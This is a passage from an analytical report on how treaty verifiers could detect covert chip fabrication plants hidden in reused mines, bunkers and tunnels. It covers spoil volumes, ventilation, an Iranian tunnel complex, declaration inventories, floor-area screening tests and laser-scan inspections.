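Crews removed more than 140,000 tons of limestone, according to *Sixty Years in a Cave!* (Buck, 2020). That is about 50,000 cubic metres, roughly a third of the pilot line's volume. Digging out that much over the 220,000 square feet of floor the company now reports would leave only 2.4 metres of headroom, so crews probably removed more or the floor area is a rough figure. Neighbours were content as long as they thought the dig was an ordinary limestone mine. The crew ran two crushers in the car park and sold the rock and gravel, but giant piles stood outside for years.

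### Signs of renewed work

An older tunnel complex near Pickaxe Mountain in Iran shows what reactivation can look like from above. Albright and colleagues report that the complex dates from 2007, lay dormant for more than a decade and slowly came back into use from about 2020. Its two entrances now have security buildings, and movable roadblocks protect the upper one. Crews also built an extension there with alcoves that could house utilities. In August 2025 they were reinforcing the entrances and alcoves with thick concrete slabs and burying them in soil.

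These are clear signs that Iran was using the site again. They don't show whether crews enlarged the tunnels, and the analysts could not tell whether Iran had moved enriched uranium or valuable equipment inside.

| Sign at an old site | Documented example | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed traffic and security | Iran's 2007 complex | The mine or factory never stopped working |
| Work on the portal | Iran's 2007 complex | The portal already admits trucks |
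| Fresh spoil | DUNE | The old space is large enough, or the rock stays in disused tunnels |
| New air shafts | Tencent's data centre | An old tunnel can carry the air |
| More power | Lefdal | An old factory already has a large supply |
| New water supply | Rennesøy's intake from the fjord | The pipe is small or under water |

Air is harder to supply than power at many old sites. The first Jinping laboratory gets 4,500 cubic metres of fresh air an hour through a pipe 55 centimetres wide and 10 kilometres long. The pilot line would need about 60 times as much. But one of the Jinping road tunnels could carry that much air at only 2 metres a second, so a builder with a spare tunnel might not need a new shaft.

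Spoil remains the best sign at sites where the builder has to widen existing tunnels. In the earlier example, the remaining 90,000 cubic metres would fill about 9,000 trucks, or 33 a day for nine months. Digging would take less time than at a new site, so monthly imaging would give only four or five clear images if cloud or darkness obscured half of them. At a mine like Lefdal, there may be too little spoil to notice.

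### An inventory of old tunnels

The best way for a verifier to deal with reuse is to find out which underground spaces already exist. An agreement could require each member to declare its mines, bunkers and large tunnels when it joins, with their location, dimensions, purpose and current use. An undeclared tunnel would then be a violation regardless of what it contained. This would make an inspection easier to justify, because it is much easier to prove that a portal exists than to prove what lies behind it.

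Members could leave sites out, so the verifier would have to check the list against old satellite images. For mines, it could also check production records. A mine that has sold 10 million tonnes of limestone must have removed nearly 4 million cubic metres of rock, so a declaration of only 1 million cubic metres would need explaining. The difference might be an open pit, a collapsed area or refilled tunnels.

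Two rough tests could then identify the sites that need the most attention:

- Does the site have at least 4,600 m² of floor with 15 metres of height?
- If not, does it have at least 18,400 m² of floor in all?

Lefdal passes the first test by a wide margin, and SubTropolis passes the second. Rennesøy passes the second only if both storeys count. A site that fails both would need new digging before it could hold even the pilot line, and there is a good chance that satellite images would show the spoil. At a site that passes either test, the verifier can't rely on seeing spoil and would need to look inside.

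Any missile base with more than about 3 kilometres of 6-metre tunnel would pass the second test. Adding a minimum ceiling height of 6.7 metres would exclude many of those bases, but this requirement assumes that a secret fab needs the newest scanner.

Inspectors could scan the listed sites with lasers on their first visit and repeat the scan later. Comparing the scans would unmistakably show if a 10-by-8-metre tunnel had been enlarged into a fab hall, even if all the rock had stayed underground. A repeat visit can also show that a site has not changed, as it did at Kumchang-ri in 2000. Between visits, satellite images could reveal activity that contradicts the declaration, such as trucks at a mine listed as closed.

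Civilian conversions leave records too. According to *Military to Market* (2026), an account by the law firm DLA Piper, the municipality had to rezone the military site at Rennesøy and commission an impact assessment covering landslide risk and ground strength. A verifier could ask for similar documents when an old bunker gets a new tenant, though their absence would mean less in a country that doesn't require them.

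The right to enter would have to be in the agreement from the start. Teague and colleagues consider underwater surveys and sensors near another state's coast intrusive enough to need express permission, and walking through a military tunnel is at least as intrusive. They also argue that a state that rejects such monitoring attracts suspicion, which is fair for a disused mine, where the owner has little to lose from a visit. But at a missile base, the verifier might have to settle for measurements at the portals, such as how much power goes in and whether the air coming out contains traces of acids and solvents.
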